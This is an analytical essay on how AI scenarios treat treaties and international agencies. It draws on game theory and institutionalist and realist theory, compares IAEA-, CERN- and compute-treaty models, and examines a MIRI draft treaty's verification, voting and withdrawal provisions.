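# What AI scenarios assume when they include a treaty or an international agency

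## The theory behind cooperation between rival states

Scenarios are stories about how the future could unfold. Governments, companies and research groups write them to prepare for several possibilities instead of relying on a single forecast. A *scenario set* is a group of these stories that their writers publish together for readers to compare. The stories differ along one or more *axes*, which are questions about the future with more than one possible answer, such as whether AI systems will automate AI research or whether one country will hold a long lead. A *branch* is the path a story takes once its writers have picked an answer. A *treaty branch* is a path in which states create a binding agreement or an international body for AI.

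The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, built its set of AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations of answers. It removed the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into roughly ten stories. One of the questions is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, will set up a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above a certain threshold.

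Plan A, a scenario-style proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a branch with a treaty between the United States and China. In the economist Li Gan's summary, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI systems), and inspectors count chips and audit data centres.

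Whether a branch like this is plausible depends largely on why states that distrust each other would make and keep an agreement that no world government can enforce. This is an old question in international relations. Liberal institutionalism holds that self-interested states can cooperate because institutions supply information, make bargaining easier and make reciprocity workable. Realism, the rival theory, holds that states' fear for their security and relative power limits what any institution can do. Both schools usually begin with the same game-theory model.

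### The prisoners' dilemma

Suppose two states, A and B, have signed a treaty that caps compute. Each can honour the cap or secretly train a larger model. If both honour it, each gets the reward for cooperation, R. If only one cheats, it gets the temptation payoff, T, and the other gets the sucker's payoff, S. If both cheat, each gets the punishment payoff, P. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In the table, A's payoff comes before B's.

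| | B honours the cap | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A honours the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by cheating, whatever B does. Cheating brings A 5 instead of 3 if B complies, and 1 instead of 0 if B cheats. B reasons the same way, so both cheat and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had complied.

The exact numbers are a convention. The game is a prisoners' dilemma because T > R > P > S and R exceeds the average of T and S. Here 3 exceeds 2.5, so steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other. The political scientist Robert Keohane uses 4, 3, 2 and 1 in *After Hegemony* (1984), the best-known statement of the institutionalist case, and the logic is the same. He takes from the game a warning against blaming discord on the character of the states involved, since two ordinary governments, neither reckless nor malicious, can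 end up in the bottom right-hand corner, where both defect.

The result changes if the same two states play repeatedly. A state that cheats gains 2 points in that round, but if its partner then cheats in return, it loses 2 points in every later round in which both cheat. Keohane relies here on Robert Axelrod, who ran computer simulations of the repeated game and found that a simple strategy called tit for tat does well in many settings. A player using it cooperates in the first round, then copies whatever the other player did last. If both players follow it, they cooperate throughout. These results assume that the players care enough about future rounds and that neither can end the game by winning it.

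### Keohane's argument

Hegemony is the dominance of one state over the rest, and Keohane's title refers to a worry of the early 1980s. The United States had built the post-war trade and monetary order, and many scholars expected that order to weaken as the country's relative power declined. Keohane set out to show that cooperation could continue without a dominant power. For the sake of argument, he accepted the realists' assumption that states are rational egoists and asked whether their pessimism about cooperation followed from it.

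Keohane distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, which is rare, each state's policy already suits the others, so nobody has to adjust. Cooperation happens when policies conflict, or might, and governments change them to fit. Rivalry alone is therefore not a reason to reject a scenario's treaty branch, since states with no conflict of interest would have nothing to negotiate. By the same definition, a scenario in which Washington and Beijing simply come to want the same thing contains no cooperation, and Keohane's theory offers no support for it.

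Repetition makes cooperation possible, but many bargains that would benefit both sides still never happen. Keohane explains this using the economics of market failure, including George Akerlof's account of used cars. The owner of a sound car knows it is sound, but the buyer cannot tell and offers less to cover the risk of a bad one. The owner may refuse, and a sale that would have benefited both falls through. A government that sincerely intends to honour a compute cap is in a similar position, because its rivals cannot tell that it is sincere.

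Ronald Coase's theorem applies to cases such as a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing of the laundry next door. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000, while the laundry would have to spend $20,000 on drying indoors. Even if the law allows the factory to pollute, the laundry can offer it $15,000 to stop, and both are better off. Coase's result holds if a legal framework fixes who is liable, everyone has perfect information and bargaining costs nothing. World politics meets none of these conditions. Keohane inverts the theorem and argues that the absence of these conditions gives states a reason to build institutions that come closer to meeting them. He calls these institutions *regimes*, meaning the rules, procedures and bodies that govern one issue between states.

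Regimes make bargaining easier. Governments that share a standing forum, a secretariat and settled principles don't have to arrange each negotiation from scratch or reopen the basics whenever a new question comes up. Regimes also make it easier to trade a concession on one issue for a concession on another. When a separate ministry handles each issue, a swap always leaves one ministry worse off, and that ministry resists, but negotiators who handle several issues together can settle the trade among themselves. However, Keohane notes that swaps between issues under different regimes stay difficult and may become harder. This is a difficulty for a scenario branch in which China accepts limits on AI in return for concessions on, say, tariffs.

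Keohane considers providing information the most important function of regimes. Regimes arrange monitoring, bring officials into regular contact, and set standards by which governments can judge one another's conduct, so each government has a better idea of what the others are likely to do. Secretive governments are at a disadvantage, because partners who cannot see how a government reaches its decisions will doubt its commitment and value any deal with it less. Keohane cites the strategist Thomas Schelling, who remarked that a state trying to prove it was not planning a surprise attack would not find it enough "just to tell the truth", because the other side needs some way to authenticate the facts.

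Keohane also describes a problem of self-selection that applies to any shared laboratory. Weak states are keen to join because they have much to gain from pooled research and little to contribute, while the strong states the project needs have less reason to join. One study he cites found that commercial interests and national rivalries appeared to have blocked extensive cooperation in the energy research programme of the International Energy Agency, a body of oil-consuming countries.

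A government that has signed an agreement may later find that one of the rules hurts it. Keohane imagines a government whose makers of nuts and bolts press it to impose import quotas in breach of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Taken alone, the quotas would benefit the government, but the breach would make it harder to open foreign markets for its semiconductors, so it may well hold back. Keohane relies more on reputation than on formal retaliation to deter violations. Retaliation also hurts the government that carries it out, and by the time he wrote, governments had used GATT's provisions for it only once, to no effect. A damaged reputation hurts only the violator, and makes every later agreement it wants harder to get.

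A footnote in the book limits this argument, and for AI it may matter more than the text. It credits Heymann with the point that reputation restrains a party only if its actions are not secret and the others can still retaliate effectively. Reputation would therefore not restrain a party that hid a training run or gained too large a lead for the others to retaliate effectively.

The theory also holds that regimes are easier to maintain than to create. Governments have already done the work of building the regime, and the information it produces becomes useful in its own right, so they tend to amend an unsatisfactory regime instead of starting over. Creating one may take a dominant power, as with GATT and the International Monetary Fund after 1945, or a sudden crisis, as with the International Energy Agency. A scenario branch with a treaty can therefore use this reasoning to support what happens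 after the treaty is signed, but the reasoning gives much less support for the signing itself.

Keohane wrote mainly about trade, money and oil among advanced market economies. Those governments can usually stop cooperating when they discover that a partner is reneging, and they have little use for force against one another, so a sudden attack is unlikely to end their dealings. A scenario about two nuclear-armed states competing over a technology that one might use to overpower the other has to justify both assumptions.

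### Payoffs, the future and the number of players

In 1985 the journal *World Politics* published a symposium that extended the argument beyond economics. Its introduction, Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, used three sets of conditions from game theory to explain when states cooperate. Axelrod and Keohane used the same three in their article for the symposium, *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*.

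The payoffs determine which game the states are playing. Keohane illustrates this with two prisoners who belong to the Mafia. If confessing means death on release, silence becomes the better choice for each, and the dilemma disappears. The payoffs could change in a similar way with AI if both governments came to believe that a race carried a serious risk of catastrophe for everyone. Suppose the payoff for cheating on a partner that complied (T) fell from 5 to 2, while the payoff for mutual compliance (R) stayed at 3. Neither government would then want to cheat on a partner that complied. Each would still want to cheat if it expected the other to cheat, because it would get 1 instead of 0. The obstacle would be distrust rather than greed, and inspection is much better suited to reducing distrust.

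The *shadow of the future* is the influence that expected later dealings have on a state's choices today. It is stronger when states expect to keep dealing with each other and care about the outcomes, and weaker when leaders are desperate or believe the contest is about to be decided.

Reciprocity is harder to sustain among many states because it requires them to know who cheated and to respond to that state specifically. This is simple with two parties. In a large group, a single violation may not hurt anyone enough to provoke a response, and each member can hope that another will enforce the agreement. The two-party pause in Plan A is therefore easier to enforce than the agreement among twenty or more parties in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. But the larger agreement covers more of the places where someone could build a dangerous system, so a scenario writer has to choose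 between easier enforcement and wider coverage.

### The realist reply

John Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) starts from premises that mostly overlap with Keohane's but reaches the opposite conclusion. It assumes that no authority stands above states, that every state has some capacity to attack others, and that no state can be certain of another's intentions, which may change. It also assumes that states want above all to survive and think strategically about how to do so. Mearsheimer infers that states compete permanently for security. In his view, states still cooperate, but only as far as this competition allows, and a state that worries about its rival's relative gains may turn down a deal that would leave both better off. He concludes that institutions reflect the distribution of power and the calculations of the great powers, and that they have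 "minimal influence on state behavior".

For AI, this means a compute treaty between two equals would reflect a balance that already existed. If one side pulled ahead, the treaty would lose its basis, however good its inspectors were.

Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in the same journal, *International Security*, with *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They accepted that states build institutions out of self-interest and that power shapes the result, but asked why governments would invest so much in institutions that made no difference. They also argued that institutions can matter in military affairs as well as economics, because states in both areas are uncertain about what others are doing and institutions can reduce that uncertainty. They claimed that institutions sometimes matter and that researchers should find out when.

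Governments' investment in institutions suggests that institutions matter, but governments might also pay for a body that merely administers a bargain they would have kept anyway. The two schools disagree about whether the same states, with the same power and interests, would have behaved differently without the rules and the inspectors. There are fewer historical tests of this in security than in trade, since formal arms control between rivals is rare. Because an agency may change nothing, including one in a scenario's treaty branch proves little, and the writer has to show which decision the agency changes, and how.

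### The four premises

The institutionalist argument, when applied to AI rather than trade, depends mostly on four claims. A scenario branch with a treaty or international agency relies on these claims even if they are unstated.

*Repeated interaction* is the premise that rivals expect to deal with each other again, so cheating now would hurt them later. This premise fails if one side expects to win a decisive advantage, a lead so large that the other side can no longer resist or retaliate. The side that expects to win then has no reason to fear retaliation, so its sensible move is to cheat.

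*Verifiability* is the premise that each party can detect a serious violation within the response window, the time between the start of the violation and the point when responding no longer helps. If inspectors need longer than that, a state that honours the treaty may unknowingly receive the sucker's payoff, the outcome for a party that cooperates while its rival cheats. A prudent government will not sign a treaty that carries this risk.

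*Issue linkage* is the premise that states can combine separate issues in one bargain so that each party gains overall. The country ahead in AI usually gives up more by stopping than the country behind, and it will want something in return, perhaps on trade or regional security. If no such exchange is possible, the leading country stays out. A bargain on AI alone could work without linkage if each party gains from it, but the scenario's writer then has to show that each does.

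*Regime stickiness* is the premise that an agreement, once made, outlasts changes in power, leaders and interests. Plan A runs from 2029 to 2040, a period that includes at least two American presidential elections and possibly many changes in who leads in AI. If the premise is false, states in this branch could still sign an agreement, but the branch could not reach its ending.

A strong premise does not make up for one that fails. For example, perfect inspection does not help a state that can no longer act on what the inspectors find, and the expectation of dealing with each other far into the future does not deter a state whose cheating will go unnoticed.

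### Arguing for a premise and stipulating it

Writers argue for a premise when they give a reason for it that a reader can examine, such as a precedent, a mechanism or a calculation, and stipulate it when they take it as given. The two are easy to confuse because scenario branches with a treaty often include good reasons for *wanting* one. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, explains its treaty question by noting that effective governance will likely require a global framework, since individual actors have an incentive to push ahead regardless of the collective risk. This is a fair argument that an agreement would be valuable, but the same incentive is also a reason to expect states to refuse one.

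A set of scenarios that explores what a treaty would change has to assume a treaty in at least one of them, and setting a yes-or-no question to "yes" is an honest way to do that. It is a mistake, though, to cite the resulting story as evidence that a treaty is likely.

Gan gives an example of how to argue for verifiability. He states how fast compute grows, how far the follower trails the leader and what monitoring costs, then calculates how long each country could still answer a secret advance by the other. In his main example, a voluntary pause holds for about nineteen months, compared with the five years in Plan A. He presents the inputs as illustrative, and several are guesses. But a reader who expects slower compute growth or cheaper monitoring can change the inputs and see whether the treaty would still hold.

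## What an IAEA, a CERN or a compute treaty for AI requires of states

"An IAEA for AI", "a CERN for AI" and "an AI treaty" require very different things of states, though scenario writers often treat them as roughly the same. An inspection agency requires governments to let foreign officials look at their data centres. A shared laboratory requires them to fund it and agree on who owns what it produces. A compute treaty requires them to stop doing something they may badly want to do. Each depends on a different mix of the four premises, so judging a branch starts with finding out which one it contains, whatever its writers call it. For example, the framework in the Centre for Future Generations' question is a compute treaty because it restricts the models that its members may develop.

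### An inspection agency on the model of the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency grew out of a proposal that President Eisenhower made to the United Nations in December 1953. States approved its statute in 1956, and it started work in 1957. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes its three main tasks. The agency sets standards for safeguards, which are the checks that show whether a state is diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons, carries out monitoring and inspections, and promotes nuclear research and shares the benefits. Article II of the statute puts promotion first, requiring the agency to seek to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". It then requires the agency to ensure, as far as it can, that its assistance does not serve a military purpose.

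The commitment not to build a nuclear weapon comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), not from the IAEA's statute. The NPT entered into force in 1970, more than a decade after the agency was founded. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards. All parties also agree not to export nuclear material or processing equipment to those states unless the material is under safeguards.

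Scenario branches often merge the agency and the treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists the IAEA and the NPT as separate agreements in a footnote, yet elsewhere refers to the NPT's Board of Governors, which belongs to the IAEA. The difference matters because the IAEA and the NPT required different things of governments. A branch in which states found an agency shows that they will fund inspectors and share technology, but not that any of them will give up a capability.

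The IAEA also grew slowly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and Belfield notes that states agreed on the model text for full inspections in the early 1970s, thirteen years after the agency's founding. Today 178 of the 193 UN member states belong to it. If inspectors in a scenario get full access a year after an AI agency is founded, the writer should explain why the process was so much faster than the IAEA's, which took well over a decade.

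A more serious problem with the analogy is that safeguards under the NPT bind states that have no nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have voluntarily opened some civilian sites, but they never placed their arsenals under the agency. In AI, the states that most need watching are the United States and China, whose position resembles that of the nuclear powers. An agency that inspected them would have to impose on the leading states the kind of checks that the IAEA requires only of others. The closer precedents are treaties between Washington and Moscow, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991. Scher and colleagues point out that those treaties left verification to the two parties.

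*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the IAEA as one of several models for an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. The paper orders the options for monitoring by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on themselves, as under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a more intrusive option, an international body checks whether each country's own regulation is adequate, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. In the most intrusive, which resembles the IAEA, inspectors go into large data centres. A scenario can use the phrase "an IAEA for AI" for any of these, although self-reporting requires almost nothing of a government.

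Agreement gets harder as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Governments may fear that a rival will cheat undetected, or that inspectors will pass their secrets to that rival. Ho and colleagues note that negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. They expect adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, but add that the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. They also see two problems that nuclear inspectors did not face on the same scale. International standards take a long time to write while AI changes quickly, and billions of people already use AI, so the organisation would have to decide which systems to leave alone.

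Ho and colleagues suggest giving states incentives to join. Members could receive access to advanced AI or computing power, and could refuse to import AI from countries without a certificate, much as states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions that lack ICAO certification. These incentives have much less force on a country that already has its own frontier developers and chips than on one that wants something it cannot make for itself.

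Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would have a double mandate like the IAEA's, to promote frontier AI and to ensure that developers build it safely and securely. A scenario branch that uses the agency to halt AI therefore departs from the proposal. States would give up some privacy and some freedom to set their own standards. Companies would notify governments before the largest training runs and submit models to outside tests, and the agency would check that members followed common rules. Belfield proposes building the agency in five phases, beginning with the government institutes that already test AI models and ending with trial inspections of data centres.

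Belfield thinks China would probably not be a member, for three reasons: the general antagonism between Washington and Beijing, Chinese objections to American controls on chip exports, and Western worries about espionage. He thinks an agency of American allies is more likely. Such an agency could still do useful work, but a scenario that relies on it to end a race between the United States and China assumes it can do more than Belfield expects.

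Belfield's scheme includes a second agreement, the Secure Chips Agreement, as the counterpart of the NPT. Its parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that comply with the agency's safeguards. Belfield gives several reasons why this could work. A buyer could not rely on a stockpile for long, because new chips overtake old ones within a few years. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of nuclear exporters, has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The key chip companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The controls would cover only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so they would not affect ordinary electronics.

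This arrangement trades inspection for technology, much as the NPT does. Belfield acknowledges its drawbacks. A country that cannot buy chips has a reason to smuggle them, to find training methods that need fewer of them, or to build its own industry. Large buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent a division between states that are allowed the chips and states that are not. In September 2024, Belfield judged that smuggling was small and that full self-sufficiency for China was years if not decades away. A year later, Scher and colleagues noted that China's emerging supply chain already produced some notable AI chips. The later a chip agreement begins in a scenario, the weaker the assumption that withholding chips will influence Beijing.

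Critics of the IAEA analogy object that AI is software, which can't be weighed or locked up like uranium. Belfield replies that this is true of a finished model but not of the training process. If current trends hold, a frontier training run in 2030 would use tens of millions of chips and about five gigawatts of electricity, roughly what a city of a million people needs. His key assumption is that compute will remain important, and he says his scenarios would lose much of their point if it didn't. Even if it does, someone can copy a finished model onto a set of drives, so an agency that monitors training must succeed before the run ends.

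Belfield also relies on a form of regime stickiness, expecting existing rules to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. One of those rules, Executive Order 14110, required American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations, a count of calculations). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, four months after Belfield wrote. One reversal does not refute the theory, but it weakens any scenario branch in which national rules grow steadily into an international agency without anyone having to defend them.

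### A shared laboratory on the model of CERN

In 1953, twelve European states signed the convention that created CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, and it came into force the following year. Particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. The convention bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Members contribute according to their national income, and their physicists share the machines near Geneva.

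CERN's members gave up little beyond money and some control over where it went. They kept their own laboratories, and countries outside the organisation built competing accelerators. Members also had little to gain from cheating, because everyone could see who had paid and nobody could use a secret particle physics experiment to overpower a neighbour. CERN is evidence that states can fund science together for a very long time, but almost no evidence about whether they can restrain one another.

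States setting up a CERN for AI would therefore mostly face the usual problems of a joint venture, which are agreeing on who pays, who hosts and who owns the results. All three are harder to agree on for AI than they were for physics.

Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 would require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. CERN's budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so even the low end of that estimate would take more than a century of contributions at the present rate. Governments could fund a smaller laboratory, but it would not be at the frontier.

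The choice of host country matters more for a joint AI project than for a particle collider. The host government could seize the chips and the model in a crisis, which was never a serious worry with a collider. Members would want some protection against this, perhaps by dividing the hardware among several countries or requiring several governments to approve its use.

CERN publishes its results, so its members never had to settle who owns them. A laboratory that built a dangerous AI model could not publish it, so its members would have to agree on who may use the model, for what, and what a departing member may take along. Ho and colleagues face this problem with their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would give more of the world access to advanced AI, because the most beneficial systems may also be general-purpose, open to misuse and easy to spread. They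 consider excluding states that are likely to use the technology for non-peaceful ends, or requiring members to join a wider system of rules. Either step would make the project less like CERN and more like an inspection agency.

Ho and colleagues compare only a more modest body, the AI Safety Project, to CERN. It would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to advanced models to work on reducing the risks. States would give up little beyond funds. However, companies may not open their models to outsiders, and moving safety specialists out of the leading companies might do more harm than good. In a scenario, such a project could improve safety techniques, but it would not give any state a reason to slow its AI development.

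Miles Brundage, who co-wrote that paper while a researcher at OpenAI, proposed something larger in December 2024, a "CERN for AI". Scher and colleagues group it with plans for a joint global project to develop AI so that countries do not have to race. Belfield proposes a narrower partnership between companies and governments, led by the United States and its allies. He would begin with a pilot project, then bring in the remaining projects, and leave agreements with adversaries until last. The partnership could be more secure and more legitimate than a private or national megaproject, but at first it would pool the resources of only one side of the race.

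Whether a joint laboratory reduces the danger depends on what happens to the companies that already build frontier AI. Governments find it easiest to create a new public laboratory and let those companies carry on. The new laboratory brings jobs and prestige, and in Europe it also appeals to people who want to depend less on American firms. But it would start well behind the leading companies and add another competitor to the race. To end the race, the companies, including those in China, would have to pause their own work and merge into the shared project. They would resist that strongly, and so would governments that regard them as national assets. In 2026, sceptics of a CERN for AI argued for these reasons that a new laboratory alone would do little for safety and that a merger is politically unrealistic.

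The argument is strong if safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will. It is weaker for someone who thinks the main shortage is research, because even a laboratory that trailed the frontier could give safety researchers more computing power than universities can. Someone with that view would have no reason to reject this modest version, though they still could not expect it to stop a race.

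The ambitious version, in which the leading AI companies merge into one international project, has a failed precedent. In 1946 the United States proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, under which the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. A merger of AI companies raises a similar problem, because someone has to hand over their models first. It also needs assurance that nobody is training a rival system elsewhere, so in practice the scenario includes a compute treaty, which its writer has to defend as well.

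### A treaty that limits compute

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, published a detailed draft of such a treaty in November 2025. It aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely. They think that may take decades, whereas Plan A schedules a five-year pause.

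Any state could join the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, but the United States and China would lead it. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want to bring in nearly every state, either by offering security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure or by imposing sanctions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the NPT.

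The limits on training come in three bands:

| Size of a new training run | What the draft allows |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer submits code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free of any reporting or approval |

Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. The ceiling for new models is low compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, whereas the amount of computation is known in advance.

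To make the limits enforceable, states would locate their AI chips and move them into declared, monitored facilities within 120 days. This duty applies to any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number sixteen follows from the training limits. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so sixteen of them running at half capacity perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that speed, a training run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week and one of 10²⁴ takes two years. A group with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore easily reach the lower threshold, but reaching the upper one would be impractical.

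States would also track each new chip from the factory to its installation. Members could keep making and using chips under supervision, while non-members could normally buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. The council could cap annual production so that no country builds up enough hardware to rush to build superintelligence as soon as it leaves the agreement.

Limiting hardware would not be enough, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² after a little over four years, and nobody would have to report the training run. The draft treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. It also bans training methods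 designed to work outside monitored sites and the design of better AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that the treaty would fail without these restrictions.

The draft's restrictions on research would probably require more of governments than anything else in it. States would have to prosecute people for ordinary computer science and let foreign officials interview their researchers. Scher and colleagues find it reassuring that few people are involved. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to frontier work. But they concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI, which would be far harder to notice than a data centre.

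#### Who decides that someone has cheated

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, and would decide by consensus. A technical body would handle daily work, but either member could veto its decisions. This arrangement reflects where power lies, as a realist would expect. A scenario writer could easily miss that Washington could block a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in Nevada, and Beijing one in Sichuan, because such inspections need the council's consensus. A formal finding that someone has broken the agreement also needs consensus.

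The draft gives each power two ways around the other's veto. Each would run its own verification through its intelligence agencies, using everything the technical body collects. Any party with credible evidence of a serious violation could also take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyberattacks to air strikes on data centres. Other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. The council would review each action afterwards, again by consensus, so a council member that had launched one could block a ruling against it.

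Enforcement between the United States and China therefore rests on each country's ability to hurt the other. The inspectors and the council cannot replace that threat, but they help by supplying information that makes it more credible and false alarms less likely, as Keohane would predict.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), instead gives the council fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Most decisions, including surprise inspections, need only a majority, so no single power could block an inspection of itself. A medium-sized training run would also be approved if the agency did not respond within thirty days, whereas in the MIRI paper the American and Chinese inspectors must both agree in writing. The fifteen-seat version looks more like an international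 organisation and would restrain the great powers more, which gives them a reason to refuse it. A branch should specify its voting rule, because "the agency orders an inspection" describes different events under the two designs.

#### Leaving the treaty

The agreement has no end date. A party may withdraw, with twelve months' notice, if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues take this wording from earlier arms control treaties. During the notice period, the party must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to places that the council approves, or destroy them. After leaving, it can still face Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence.

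Scher and colleagues say that the surrender of equipment goes beyond anything they readily found in existing treaties. They also acknowledge that a state might refuse, citing North Korea, which left the NPT and accepted sanctions in order to have nuclear weapons. A government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence has no reason to spend a year dismantling the equipment it needs. For states that worry about this, they suggest stronger measures, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips, or locks that stop a chip from working unless several parties keep renewing its licence. The draft includes none of these. A scenario that adopts one deals better with withdrawal, provided that it also explains why two militaries would let a foreign power disable their chips.

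#### What the draft assumes

The plan's assumptions appear mostly in its answers to objections, and the largest concerns political will. Scher and colleagues state that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk, and they regard even a 10% chance of human extinction as sufficient reason to act. This is a coherent route to a treaty, because leaders who took that view would face different payoffs in the prisoners' dilemma, and distrust would be the main remaining obstacle. Scher and colleagues argue at length that leaders should take this view, but offer much less evidence that leaders will.

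Scher and colleagues also assume that frontier AI will keep needing large numbers of specialised chips, and that these will keep coming from a narrow supply chain. If another approach succeeded with little hardware, the agreement would no longer work. Their draft concentrates on preventing new training because, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. Once models can do that, governments must also supervise what the models are used for, which Scher and colleagues expect to be harder and more invasive. Their confidence about verification is based on the systems of 2025, so it does not automatically apply to a scenario in which states sign the treaty in 2029 or later.

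Finally, they assume that the United States will accept the loss of its technological lead, which they list among the drawbacks. The draft includes rewards for countries that join but nothing specifically to compensate the United States, so fear of extinction has to be enough to persuade it to join.

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to sign all this at once, and they sketch what they call a hypothetical scenario with six stages. It begins with a joint declaration, followed by secure lines of communication, advance notice of large training runs, and tests of verification. The full agreement comes only in the fourth stage. The earlier steps are useful to scenario writers because they give readers something to observe. A branch that moves from open rivalry to a signed treaty in one chapter leaves out the period in which each government learns whether the other keeps smaller commitments.

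### The three bodies against the four premises

In the table, a premise is essential if the body can't do its job without it, helpful if the body would work without it but be weaker, and hardly needed if its absence makes little difference. The laboratory row covers a laboratory that works alongside existing companies. A scenario branch that merges all those companies into one project belongs in the compute treaty row.

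| | Repeated interaction | Verifiability | Issue linkage | Regime stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inspection agency (IAEA)** | Helpful. The threat of losing chips or technology deters members that expect to need them later, but allies may cooperate without it. | Essential. Governments join largely to learn whether the others comply. | Essential. Most states accept inspectors because they receive technology in return. | Helpful. An agency gains powers slowly, but it can do useful work before it has them all. |
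| **Shared laboratory (CERN)** | Helpful. Members go on paying partly because they want access to later results. | Hardly needed. Members work inside the laboratory and can see who has paid. | Essential. The host gains most, so the others want contracts, posts or access to models. | Essential. The laboratory spends for years before it produces much, and the exit of a large contributor could end it. |
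| **Compute treaty** | Essential. A state that expects a decisive advantage has little reason to fear sanctions or strikes. | Essential. A hidden training run could succeed before the other side knew that it had to respond. | Helpful. A shared fear of catastrophe may be enough; without it, the leader will want payment for its lead. | Essential. A halt meant to last for decades achieves little if a party can leave and resume. |

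## How published scenarios support their treaty branches

Scenario writers rarely list the premises behind a treaty branch, so readers have to infer from the story how each premise is supported. That support falls into four grades. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern verifiability in a story where one state has hidden a data centre.

| Grade | What the writer offers | How it might read in a scenario |
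|---|---|---|
| **Stipulated** | No reason | Inspectors find the site in March. |
| **Supported by analogy** | A similar case from the past | Inspectors find the site, much as satellites found missile silos in the Cold War. |
| **Argued** | A mechanism | Inspectors find the site because it uses as much electricity as a large town and has to get rid of the heat. |
| **Modelled with stated assumptions** | A calculation with inputs that a reader can change | The site needs 150 megawatts. Auditors check every supply above 50 megawatts once a year, so they find it within twelve months. |

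The grade rates the support for a premise, and a premise with a low grade can still be true. A model with guessed inputs may be less convincing than a plain argument about heat and electricity, but a reader who doubts one of the model's inputs can change it and see whether the treaty still holds. An analogy depends on how closely the two cases match. The IAEA, for example, is a weak precedent for inspectors in American and Chinese data centres, because it never inspected the nuclear powers' arsenals.

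Three events usually determine a scenario's grades. The first is the signing, when the leading country gives up some of its lead and the other country lets in inspectors. The writer needs a reason for each concession, and those reasons show how the story handles repeated interaction and issue linkage. The second is the first suspected violation. The writer has to explain who notices, how long it takes and who decides what to do, and that explanation determines the grade for verifiability. The third is the first change of leader, which tests regime stickiness because the new leader did not negotiate the deal and may have campaigned against it.

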